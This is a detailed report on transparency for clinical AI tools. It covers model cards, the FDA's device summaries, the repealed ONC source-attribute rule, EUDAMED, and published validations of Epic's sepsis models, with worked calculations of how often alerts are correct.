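The report's readers make different decisions. A purchasing committee decides whether to buy the tool, and the hospital's technical staff decide where to set the alert threshold and what to monitor. A clinician decides whether to act on one alert, and may have less than a minute to read about it. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles that the FDA wrote with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024, recommends detailed information for people choosing a device, and on-screen instructions or warnings at risky steps for people using it.

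### From model cards to "nutrition labels"

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 for machine learning in general. This short document accompanies a trained model and covers its intended uses, data and performance. They wanted developers to report performance separately for groups such as men and women, because a good average can hide poor performance for one group.

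In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University adapted the idea for clinicians. Their one-page "Model Facts" label resembles a medicine label, with directions for use and warnings about when not to use the model. Their worked example was a sepsis model from their own hospital.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US industry group, completed a draft of its own card in October 2024. The imaging company Aidoc filled in the first one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The organization rolling out AI ‘nutrition labels’ for healthcare*, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, described health systems that are buying AI as the card's main readers. CHAI also runs a public registry of completed cards.

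CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* groups results under usefulness, fairness and safety. For each group, the developer states the purpose of the measure, reports and interprets the result, describes the test data, and justifies the testing method. Having to justify the method makes it harder to present a weak test as a strong one, but the developer still chooses the measures.

CHAI's *Applied Model Card* covers the AI "solution", which CHAI distinguishes from the AI system. The system also includes the hospital's infrastructure and the staff who work with the tool. A developer could therefore complete the card accurately without knowing whether anyone at the hospital checks the output.

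### The 31 source attributes

The most detailed American list of contents comes from HTI-1, a rule for certified health record software written by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide for software developers, reproduces the text. Developers who supplied a predictive tool with their software had until the end of 2024 to describe it under 31 headings, called source attributes. ONC finalised the repeal of this requirement in October 2026, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. CHAI's card still contains much of the list because CHAI had designed it to satisfy HTI-1.

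| Group | What the developer had to describe | Attributes | Of these, "not available" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | Name and contact details; source of funding; what the output is; what type it is, such as a prediction or recommendation | 4 | 0 |
| Purpose | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; intended role in the decision | 4 | 0 |
| Uses to avoid | Tasks, situations or populations that call for caution; known risks and limitations | 2 | 0 |
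| Training data and inputs | Who was included and excluded; which demographic and social variables the model uses; how representative the data are; how relevant they are to the intended setting | 4 | 0 |
| Fairness | Approach to making outputs fair; approach to reducing bias | 2 | 0 |
| External validation | Where it took place; who did it; how representative the patients were; how it worked | 4 | 4 |
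| Performance | Validity and fairness in data from the same source as the training data; validity and fairness in outside data; studies of effects on patients | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring | How and how often someone checks validity and fairness; validity and fairness in local data | 4 | 2 |
| Updates | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects problems | 2 | 2 |

The last column shows the rule's main limit, which is that it did not require developers to do tests they had not done. For 11 of the attributes, the software had to indicate when no information was available, so a developer who had never tested a tool at another hospital could comply by saying so. That disclosure would still be useful to a buyer.

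HTI-1 also left developers free to choose how to measure validity. A common choice is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is useful for comparing models, but a reader cannot use it alone to work out how many alerts will be false.

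Two of the fairness attributes cover the developer's approach to fairness, which a developer could describe by stating only good intentions. The fairness attributes in the performance and monitoring groups cover whether the tool was fair in particular data, which is much stronger evidence. The California Attorney General (2026) argued that model cards reveal whether a system could produce biased or incorrect conclusions, for example by describing the training data. That description can give readers reason to suspect bias, but they need results for each group of patients to know how large it is.

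Clinicians who review a tool's outputs might never have seen the attributes, because software had to make them available only to a "limited set of identified users", whom each hospital could choose. ONC also clarified that software companies did not have to describe another company's tool unless they supplied it themselves, even if its outputs appeared in their software.

Those users could edit the attributes and add new ones, so a hospital could record its own test results alongside the developer's. This was one of the rule's better ideas, because a hospital is usually the only organisation that can measure how well a tool works on that hospital's patients.

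HTI-1 was less helpful for measuring human review. It required software to let users give feedback on decision support based on published evidence, such as a guideline reminder, and to let the hospital export that feedback along with the action taken, the user and the date. A hospital needs these records to study overrides. The requirement did not extend to predictive tools, for which these records would have been at least as valuable.

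### What the FDA recommends

The FDA regulates AI-enabled devices separately from ONC, which sets rules for record software. The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends what manufacturers should include in a device's labelling. Many of the recommended items resemble ONC's source attributes, but the FDA is more specific about measurement. It recommends a confidence interval for every performance estimate and separate results for different patient groups, sites and types of equipment.

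The draft guidance also recommends reporting performance at each operating point (each alert threshold a hospital can choose) and telling users which one is active. Otherwise, a clinician might read the sensitivity for one threshold while receiving alerts based on another.

The only inputs on HTI-1's minimum list were demographic and social variables, such as race, sex and language, whereas the FDA recommends describing all the model's inputs, including clinical ones, and defining ambiguous terms. "Sex", for example, might mean sex at birth in the manufacturer's data and self-reported sex in the hospital's records. But HTI-1 included the source of funding and results in local data, which the FDA's labelling list does not.

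The FDA also suggests describing limitations that are too minor for a formal warning. For example, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, a clinician would want to know that when that form appears in the model's output.

The 2024 transparency principles are broader and include a model's "logic", or how it reaches an output. They recommend that manufacturers provide this logic when it is available and easy to understand. For many complex models it is neither, so a manufacturer could follow the principles without making the model any less opaque.

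None of this is as settled as the number of documents suggests.

| FDA document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transparency principles (2024) | Published; voluntary |
| Guidance on AI-enabled device software (January 2025) | Still a draft |
| Guidance on planned updates (August 2025) | Final |
| Discussion paper on generative AI devices (August 2026) | Early consultation; no draft guidance yet |

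The FDA listed finalising its guidance on AI-enabled device software as a second-tier priority in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with drafting guidance on generative AI. Even final guidance is not binding. The law does require labelling with adequate directions for use, and the FDA presents clear information about the model as one way to comply. The agency says only that a model card may help.

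### Reporting guidelines for research

Much of the evidence in a transparency report comes from research papers, which have their own checklists. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or test prediction models. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials of AI, and DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early evaluations in which clinicians use a tool with real patients.

Reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI are for researchers describing one study, while a model card or label summarises what is known about a product. A label might give a sensitivity of 80%, and a paper that follows TRIPOD+AI should report which patients the researchers included, how they defined the disease and how they handled missing data.

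The trial guidelines also address human review, which the source attributes barely cover. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should describe how people interacted with the AI, what expertise they needed and how its output contributed to decisions, and should analyse the AI's errors. Under DECIDE-AI, they should report how often users agreed with the system and why they departed from its recommendations. With an independent judgement of which outputs were wrong, these data could give a detection rate and a wrongful override rate. The nearest equivalent in HTI-1 was a reference to any study of the tool's effects on patients, which developers could mark "not available".

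A checklist improves the description of a study but cannot fix a poor design, and it does not help if the developer never publishes a study.

### What a reader can compute

A reader who knows a tool's sensitivity and specificity can estimate its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, for any hospital. If p is the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

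The tool from the earlier sepsis example has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. We can compare its use in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis with its use in one where 2% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital with 10% | Hospital with 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |
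| Chance of the condition without an alert | 2.4% | 0.5% |

The label is the same, but an alert is much more likely to be correct in the first hospital, and the absence of an alert is more reassuring in the second. The second hospital has a fifth as many patients with the condition but two thirds as many alerts for staff to handle.

The likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), provides a shortcut. It is 8 for this tool, so an alert multiplies the odds of disease by 8. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, and odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49. The FDA's draft guidance includes likelihood ratios among the measures manufacturers could report, and they are probably the most convenient for a clinician who knows how common a condition is on the ward.

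These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one hospital to the next. That assumption can fail badly, as it did with Epic's sepsis model.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released its proprietary sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in information for customers.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUROCs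 from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The model's use of antibiotics as an input was probably one problem. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives the doctor little new information. It can still improve the model's measured performance if researchers count predictions made after the order. Even HTI-1, a later rule with 31 attributes, would not have required Epic to list antibiotics among the inputs.

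### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, made up of many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It did better than the original at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one to give a sensitivity of 60%.

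| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A larger share of alerts was correct at MetroHealth than at Michigan because specificity was much higher there. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, which by itself would have made the share smaller. If Michigan's staff had combined MetroHealth's specificity with their own sepsis rate, they would have expected about 39% of their alerts to be correct, but only 13% were. Adjusting a label for how common a disease is therefore makes it more useful but does not replace a local test.

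The threshold varied just as much. A score of 20 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at the other three sites. Each site had trained the model on its own data, so in effect the study tested four related models with one name. Until a hospital has trained its version, the developer cannot report how that version will perform.

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. Counting those patients as missed lowers sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the model as Epic intends hospitals to use it, but a clinician who reads "60%" on a label would probably assume it covers everyone with sepsis.

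A model's positive predictive value also depends on whether it is calculated per visit or per score. At Michigan, 13% of the visits with at least one score above the threshold involved sepsis. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 3% of the individual scores above the same threshold came within 12 hours before sepsis began. The per-visit figure is more useful for deciding whom to put on a watchlist, and the per-score figure for predicting how often a nurse will respond to a false alarm.

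### Changing the definition of sepsis

Sepsis has several definitions, and a model's measured performance depends on which one researchers use. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model during 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of the visits by a definition common in research (Sepsis-3) and in 1.2% by the one Medicare uses to assess hospital quality.

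The AUROC was higher with Medicare's definition, at 0.94 against 0.89. But when the researchers set thresholds to balance sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value was lower with Medicare's definition, at 6.8% against 11.4%. A developer could make the model look better, without stating anything false, by choosing to report the AUROC with Medicare's definition.

The choice of patients also affected the results. About two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis under the research definition. These patients are often easy to tell apart from the very ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

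A third question is whether the score rises before clinicians suspect sepsis. A lactate test is a common step in investigating sepsis, and when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for one, the AUROC under the research definition again fell to 0.75. Wong and colleagues used a different method, comparing the model with clinicians' first signs of suspicion, and found drops of only 0.01 to 0.03. The second version therefore seems to give some useful early warning, but how much is uncertain.

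Both studies followed TRIPOD+AI. They show what a good research paper can add to a label and how little is public without one. Dutta and colleagues note that the full details of the model's development are available to Epic's customers. Wong and colleagues got Epic's own AUROC figures from a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company.

### One patient's score

Even a perfect transparency report would not explain why a particular patient received a particular score. A report on Epic's model could list its inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, but it could not show which of them raised that patient's score. For that, the clinician needs an explanation of the individual score, and such explanations have their own weaknesses.

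A clinician also cannot read the score as the patient's risk. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. A report could help by including a chart that converts scores into observed risks, but these would still be averages across patients.

### Models that change after the report

A transparency report describes one version of a model. The FDA lets manufacturers agree on a "predetermined change control plan" with the agency and then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the final guidance on these plans. The plans let a manufacturer fix a weakness quickly, but the performance figures in an old report may no longer apply after a change.

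A small change in a tool's accuracy can have a large effect on the number of alerts. Suppose an update to the tool in the earlier example raises its sensitivity from 80% to 85% and lowers its specificity from 90% to 85%. In the hospital where 2% of patients have the condition, the tool now finds 17 of the 20 patients per 1,000 who have it, instead of 16. But alerts rise from 114 to 164 per 1,000 patients, and positive predictive value falls from 14% to 10%.

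HTI-1 required developers to keep the attributes up to date, and the FDA's transparency principles recommend telling users when a device changes. A developer can do both quickly with its own test results, but independent evidence takes much longer. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, and Wong and colleagues published the first large external validation at several health systems in February 2026. If Epic had replaced the model every year, the version in that study would already have been replaced three times.

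## How much developers disclose

The FDA publishes a short summary of almost every AI device it authorises. One review scored 1,012 of these summaries, for devices authorised between 1970 and December 2024, on 17 kinds of information about how the developer built the model and how well it performs. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure.

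In 2021 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators issued ten voluntary principles of good machine learning practice, which include giving users clear information. Summaries published after that scored 0.88 points higher on average than earlier ones (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23), or less than one extra item out of 17. The principles may not have caused that gain, because there was no comparison group and the types of device on the market were also changing.

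The score counts how many of the 17 categories a summary covers, so it is easy to apply to a thousand documents, but it does not measure quality. A sensitivity measured on 30 scans from one hospital counts as much as one measured on 3,000 patients at 20 hospitals. A summary can also gain points for details that matter little to a clinician while omitting the one figure the clinician needs.

Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, counted 55.8% of 1,016 devices as disclosing specific information about the algorithm. To qualify, a summary only had to use a term such as "machine learning" or "deep learning", which gives readers very little information.

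### Gaps in the FDA summaries

A study published in *JAMA Health Forum* in September 2025 examined how developers reported the benefits and risks of 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Only 24% of the devices' summaries gave sensitivity, 22% gave specificity and 6% gave positive predictive value. Health risks were listed in 6% of the summaries, and 9% compared performance between groups of patients.

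The share of devices with a reported bias assessment rose from 2.5% among those cleared before 2021 to 19% among those cleared from 2021 onwards, but the share with a reported safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

A review of 692 summaries found that 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of test patients, 19% reported their age, and fewer than 1% gave socioeconomic data. According to Hayes (2025), in *Study*, a study of 903 devices found that 505 had a clinical performance study. Of those clinical studies, 29% gave separate information for men and women, and 23% did so for age groups.

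All these researchers worked from the FDA's list of AI devices, so most of the devices appear in several of the studies.

| Devices in the study | When the FDA authorised them | Selected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,012 | 1970 to 2024 | 3.3 of 17 items reported on average |
| 691 | 1995 to July 2023 | 24% reported sensitivity |
| 692 | 1995 to 2023 | 3.6% reported race or ethnicity |
| 903 | Up to August 2024 | 56% had a clinical performance study |
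| 168 | 2024 only | 15.5% reported race or ethnicity |

The first four studies all found that developers leave out a lot. Because the studies mostly examined the same documents, their agreement is evidence that the researchers read carefully but adds little evidence about how developers behave.

The 691-device study found demographic information in 4.5% of summaries and the 692-device study found it in 22%, although the two samples were nearly identical. The studies must have defined demographic information differently, so small differences between audits may reflect the researchers' definitions more than any change in disclosure.

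The last row covers a different sample than the 691- and 692-device studies. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), 26 of the 168 summaries from 2024 reported race or ethnicity, compared with 25 in the earlier review for all years up to 2023. That looks like progress from a very low level. But only 29% of the 2024 summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, so hospitals could not use the summaries of most new devices to estimate how many alerts would be correct.

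Language models now make such audits much faster. For *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 read 1,227 summaries, and its answers usually matched human readers' at least 80% of the time. The share of summaries that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from about 20% to over 50%, but the share that mentioned a prospective study, which collects data on patients from the start of the study onwards, stayed near 10%.

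### Three devices tested on patient outcomes

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and linked 34 of them (2.5%) to registered trials. They describe these trials as prospective, although their table classes four as retrospective. In three of the trials, the main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or something similar.

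The count of three is a minimum, because Abulibdeh and colleagues could have missed some trials. They took the trial registrations from the FDA's summary pages, which may omit trials that began after the device was cleared, and they acknowledge that some summaries were inaccessible. They also ran an automated search for published outcome studies, but did not search systematically for unregistered ones. Even if they had found only a tenth of the relevant trials, about 98% of devices would still have none.

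Their count of 12 devices with peer-reviewed papers includes only papers linked to the registered trials. The *JAMA Health Forum* team searched for any peer-reviewed research on each device and found some for 272 of 691. That team also reported patient outcomes for three devices, the same number as in the later result, but it counted outcomes mentioned in FDA summaries, so the match does not confirm that result.

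### What European developers publish

Devices sold in the European Union need a CE mark, which shows that they meet EU rules. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues assessed 14 CE-marked radiology products in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. They looked for answers to 55 questions on the companies' websites, in open-access papers and in EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database. Each answer scored 1 if it was fully available, 0.5 if partly available and 0 if missing.

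Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Seven products had no public information about their training data, and none had any about how the company monitored the product for bias. The highest score went to Vara, whose software the German PRAIM study used. Transpara, the program in the Swedish MASAI trial, was the only product with a published check of whether it marked the right places on the image.

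This score also gives every question equal weight, so a company could gain as much from a data-protection certificate as from publishing its product's accuracy. Fehr and colleagues spent at most ten minutes on each company's website, and one person did the scoring. They excluded papers without a company co-author, so a product that independent researchers had tested thoroughly could still score badly. The score reflects what companies tell the public, as intended, but it is a poor measure of how much evidence exists.

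Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 CE-marked products. A follow-up by Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), also titled *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that about two thirds of 173 products had such evidence by 2023. This is a large improvement, but a product needed only one accuracy study to count as having evidence. A May 2026 review of lung nodule software still found little high-level clinical evidence, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?*.

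### What EUDAMED makes public

Only four of the 14 products that Fehr and colleagues studied were in EUDAMED in January 2023, when registration was voluntary. Manufacturers have had to register new devices since 28 May 2026. According to Certification Experts' *EUDAMED device registration is now mandatory* (2026), devices already on sale had a six-month transition period, which ended in late November.

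EUDAMED is more complete as a result, but its entries contain little detail. rapath's *Device registration & UDI upload*, an unofficial guide, lists what anyone can see about a device: its name, description, intended purpose, risk class and certificate status. Fehr and colleagues found no fields for the algorithm or the training data. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* adds that the database recorded whether a device was software, but not whether it used AI.

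EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and for devices in class III, the highest risk class. Most AI software is in neither group. All 14 products in the European audit were class IIb software, so their makers could register them fully today without publishing any clinical results.

The 2026 deadline covered four of EUDAMED's six modules. One of the four is for authorities only, according to *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), a notice from the Austrian regulator BASG. The two modules outside the deadline, which cover clinical studies and reports of problems after sale, would be the most useful for judging whether a device works.

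### Tools without a device summary

Predictive models inside health record software often reach hospitals without device review, so researchers have no FDA summary to audit. Even before HTI-1's 31 source attributes were repealed, software companies only had to show them to selected users at each hospital, so researchers could not collect them in bulk from a public website and score them. Most of what the public knows about Epic's sepsis models comes from hospitals that tested them and published the results.

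General-purpose language models are even harder to audit. Only two of the 691 devices in the *JAMA Health Forum* study used generative AI. When a doctor asks a general chatbot about a diagnosis, no FDA device summary describes the chatbot's diagnostic accuracy, because its developer did not submit it as a diagnostic device. Research papers can provide some of this information, as they did for the AI Consult tool in Kenya, but each covers one version of a model in one setting.

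A few companies have taken language models through device review. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* identifies Prof Valmed as the first language model product to receive a CE mark as a class IIb device, in 2025. Prof Valmed uses ChatGPT to search a curated database of guidelines and medical papers. Its maker can describe that database and publish its own tests, but may know little about how OpenAI trained the model.

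### Missing, confidential or published elsewhere

When a summary gives no sensitivity, the developer may never have measured it, may have given it only to the regulator, or may have published it elsewhere. Only more testing can fix the first problem, while the second requires disclosure and the third might need only a link.

The audits provide some evidence for all three. In the 903-device study, almost a quarter of the summaries stated that the developer had done no clinical performance study, so disclosure is not the problem for those devices. Nearly 20% did not state whether one had been done, so nobody outside the company and the FDA can tell.

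These categories are easy to mix up. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites the same study as finding that 24% of devices had no clinical study and 44% had studies that were not reported publicly. Those figures cannot both be right if 56% of devices had a reported study, because the total would be 124%. The 44% appears to be all the remaining devices, including those whose developers said they had done no study. If so, the paper mistakenly counts devices with no study as having unpublished ones.

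Regulators see evidence that the public does not. The summaries that Li and colleagues analysed averaged 11 pages, while a full submission to the FDA often runs to hundreds. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, warn that when a summary omits a group of patients, this does not show that the FDA ignored that group. European law similarly requires manufacturers to keep extensive records for authorities and certification bodies, but not for the public. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* calls this "insider" transparency.

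Some evidence is public but hard to find. In the 692-device review, only 13 summaries (1.9%) linked to a scientific publication on the device's safety and efficacy. Yet the *JAMA Health Forum* team searched for research on almost the same devices and found relevant studies for 39%. A buyer who read only the summaries would have missed nearly all of this research. Requiring summaries to list publications would help buyers find it without revealing anything that isn't already public.

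Developers who are asked directly may still not give a clear answer. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* surveyed the developers of three medical AI tools and gave zero points for "not able to disclose", "unknown" and "no" alike. That is reasonable for measuring how much a buyer learns, but it discards the most useful part of the answers. A developer who answers "no" to a question about external validation has told the buyer an important fact, that the tool has not been externally validated.

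### Why the information stays private

Manufacturers' main stated reason for withholding information is intellectual property, the same concern that developers and investors raised in the interviews by Rai and colleagues. Trade secrecy is a plausible reason to withhold a model's design or the source of its data, but a much weaker one for leaving out sensitivity or the ages of the test patients, which would not help anyone copy the product. Many of the gaps identified in the audits are in this second kind of information, which companies could release at little commercial risk.

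The purpose of the FDA summary better explains some of these gaps. About 95% of the AI devices authorised in 2024 went through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A 510(k) summary describes the device, its testing and the basis for claiming equivalence. It is not meant to guide buyers, and confidentiality law limits what the FDA can publish from the rest of the submission.

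Regulators accept that developers' disclosures leave readers short of information. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* says that summaries may lack information some readers need, and that it is still hard to determine exactly what they need. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices*, FDA scientists have also noted that few AI products come with an explanation of the algorithm that consumers can understand.

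The FDA has other ways to monitor a device after clearance, such as reports that manufacturers must file. The team that counted the 1,357 devices says that a lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. But clinicians who cannot see the regulator's evidence have to trust its decision, and clearance through the 510(k) pathway does not mean that a device makes patients healthier.

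Developers have financial reasons not to produce evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward a start-up much more for FDA clearance than for proof of clinical benefit, and that insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not such proof exists. A trial is expensive, its results may be disappointing, and the software may have changed by the time the trial ends. None of this is unique to AI, and the study had no comparison group of other medical devices.

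### Voluntary guidance and mandatory rules

Voluntary guidance has coincided with modest gains in disclosure. Scores rose by less than one item out of 17, and testing at several sites and reporting of race became more common. The share of devices with prospective studies has not visibly increased. Some developers might have disclosed more even without the guidance, because journals and customers began to ask for it.

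The summaries allow a rough comparison with mandatory disclosure, because only some of their contents are central to the FDA's decision.

| Information in the summary | Share of summaries that gave it | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| What the device is for | 98% | 692 devices, 1995 to 2023 |
| The earlier device it resembles (510(k) only) | 97.5% | 159 devices, 2024 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 29% | 168 devices, 2024 |
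| Race or ethnicity of patients | 15.5% | 168 devices, 2024 |

Developers almost always supply the information they need for clearance. Comparing this with what they disclose voluntarily makes mandatory rules look more effective than they are, because naming an earlier device costs nothing, while measuring sensitivity in a representative group of patients can cost a great deal. Still, the comparison suggests that developers can fill in a form reliably when authorisation depends on it.

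Mandatory disclosure rules have so far been limited. Registration in EUDAMED is compulsory, but most AI developers do not have to publish performance figures there. HTI-1 required developers to disclose much more, but not to the public. No regulator has yet required public answers to a detailed list of questions for most clinical AI, so there is no direct evidence of what such a rule would achieve.

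Fehr and colleagues want that combination, with specific items written into law and published in a database such as EUDAMED. Abulibdeh and colleagues would go further by requiring developers to test a device on existing data from diverse patients before clearance, run a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and later complete a trial of at least 2,000 that measures patient outcomes. Unlike a disclosure rule alone, this would address the devices that nobody has tested properly, but it would cost far more and could delay useful tools.

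Lui and Wang doubt that longer forms will be enough. They suggest that a summary can contain plenty of technical detail without showing who is responsible for noticing that a device fails one group of patients, or how those patients could object. They present this as a hypothesis, which nobody has tested. If they are right, a developer could score 17 out of 17 and still leave a hospital unsure what to do when the device fails.

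## Whether disclosure changes what hospitals and clinicians do

A transparency report can protect a patient only if it changes a decision about the tool or its output. The United States is the best place to look for such changes, because HTI-1 required developers there to supply the 31 source attributes with the predictive tools in certified health record software. The government finalised the repeal of that requirement less than two years after it began, partly because nobody had shown that it helped.

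Suppose a hospital has a sepsis tool whose alerts are correct only 14% of the time. Six things have to happen before a report on the tool benefits a patient there:

1. The developer publishes accurate figures.
2. Someone at the hospital finds them.
3. That person reads them.
4. The reader works out that most alerts at this hospital will be false.
5. The hospital acts, for example by raising the alert threshold or having a nurse check each alert first.
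6. The change leaves patients better off. (A higher threshold spares staff some false alarms but also misses some sepsis.)

If a chain has six steps and each succeeds 80% of the time once the previous one has, the whole chain succeeds only 26% of the time. One very weak step is enough to keep the overall success rate low. If 5% of the intended readers open the report, for example, better writing cannot raise that rate above 5%.

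The effect of disclosure depends heavily on its intended reader. A purchasing committee that reads the report once can reject the tool, or change its threshold, for every patient in the hospital. To get the same benefit at the bedside, most of the clinicians who receive alerts would have to read the report and remember it. The report could therefore do a lot of good even if almost no clinicians used it at the bedside, and much of the argument over the American rule is about this possibility.

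### The repeal of the American rule

The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes HTI-1 as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. ONC, the agency responsible, was still promoting it to doctors at the end of 2024, and in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged them to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

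A year later ONC proposed to drop the requirement. In the proposal, quoted by Healthcare Dive (2025), ONC said there was "no publicly available evidence" that transparency had led to positive effects on patient care. Its examples of such effects were hospitals removing deficient algorithms or testing a tool on local data. Both are changes in what hospitals do (step 5), so ONC was asking for less than evidence that patients were healthier.

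The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the repeal in a comment letter that also sets out ONC's reasons for proposing it. ONC argued that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that no public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or edited one. It also argued that companies outside the certification programme sold similar AI without facing the same rule, and that removing the rule would encourage innovation.

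ONC finalised the repeal on 26 October 2026 as part of HTI-5, a rule that removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, adds that ONC had seen no benefits that justified the cost and thought the requirement fell on a fairly small group of developers. Developers still have to comply until the repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026.

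HTI-5 also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. According to Pennic, certification bodies will no longer audit how developers watch for drift, a gradual change in a model's performance as patients or medical practice change. The law firm Reed Smith notes that ONC's proposal still required certified software to support predictive tools.

This second repeal, of developers' duty to look for risks in their tools and fix them, has received less attention than the first. The agency's main argument, that clinicians lack interest, does not justify it. A developer who finds and fixes risks can protect patients even if no clinician hears about it, whereas a model card is useless unless someone reads it. ONC's other reasons, cost and overlap with the FDA, could still justify ending the duty.

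Many predictive tools inside record software never go through FDA device review, and the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) told ONC that recent FDA guidance had further narrowed the agency's oversight of decision-support software. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal protection left for tools outside the FDA's remit. That rule puts duties on hospitals and clinicians, who will now need another way to get the necessary information from developers.

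### Whether anyone read the attributes

ONC made a stronger claim in the final rule than in the proposal. In the proposal, it said there was no public evidence that anyone opened the attributes. In the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic, it said that clinicians rarely opened them. The earlier claim could be true just because nobody had published any figures, but the later one needs usage data, which health record software could in principle supply by logging each time someone opens the attributes.

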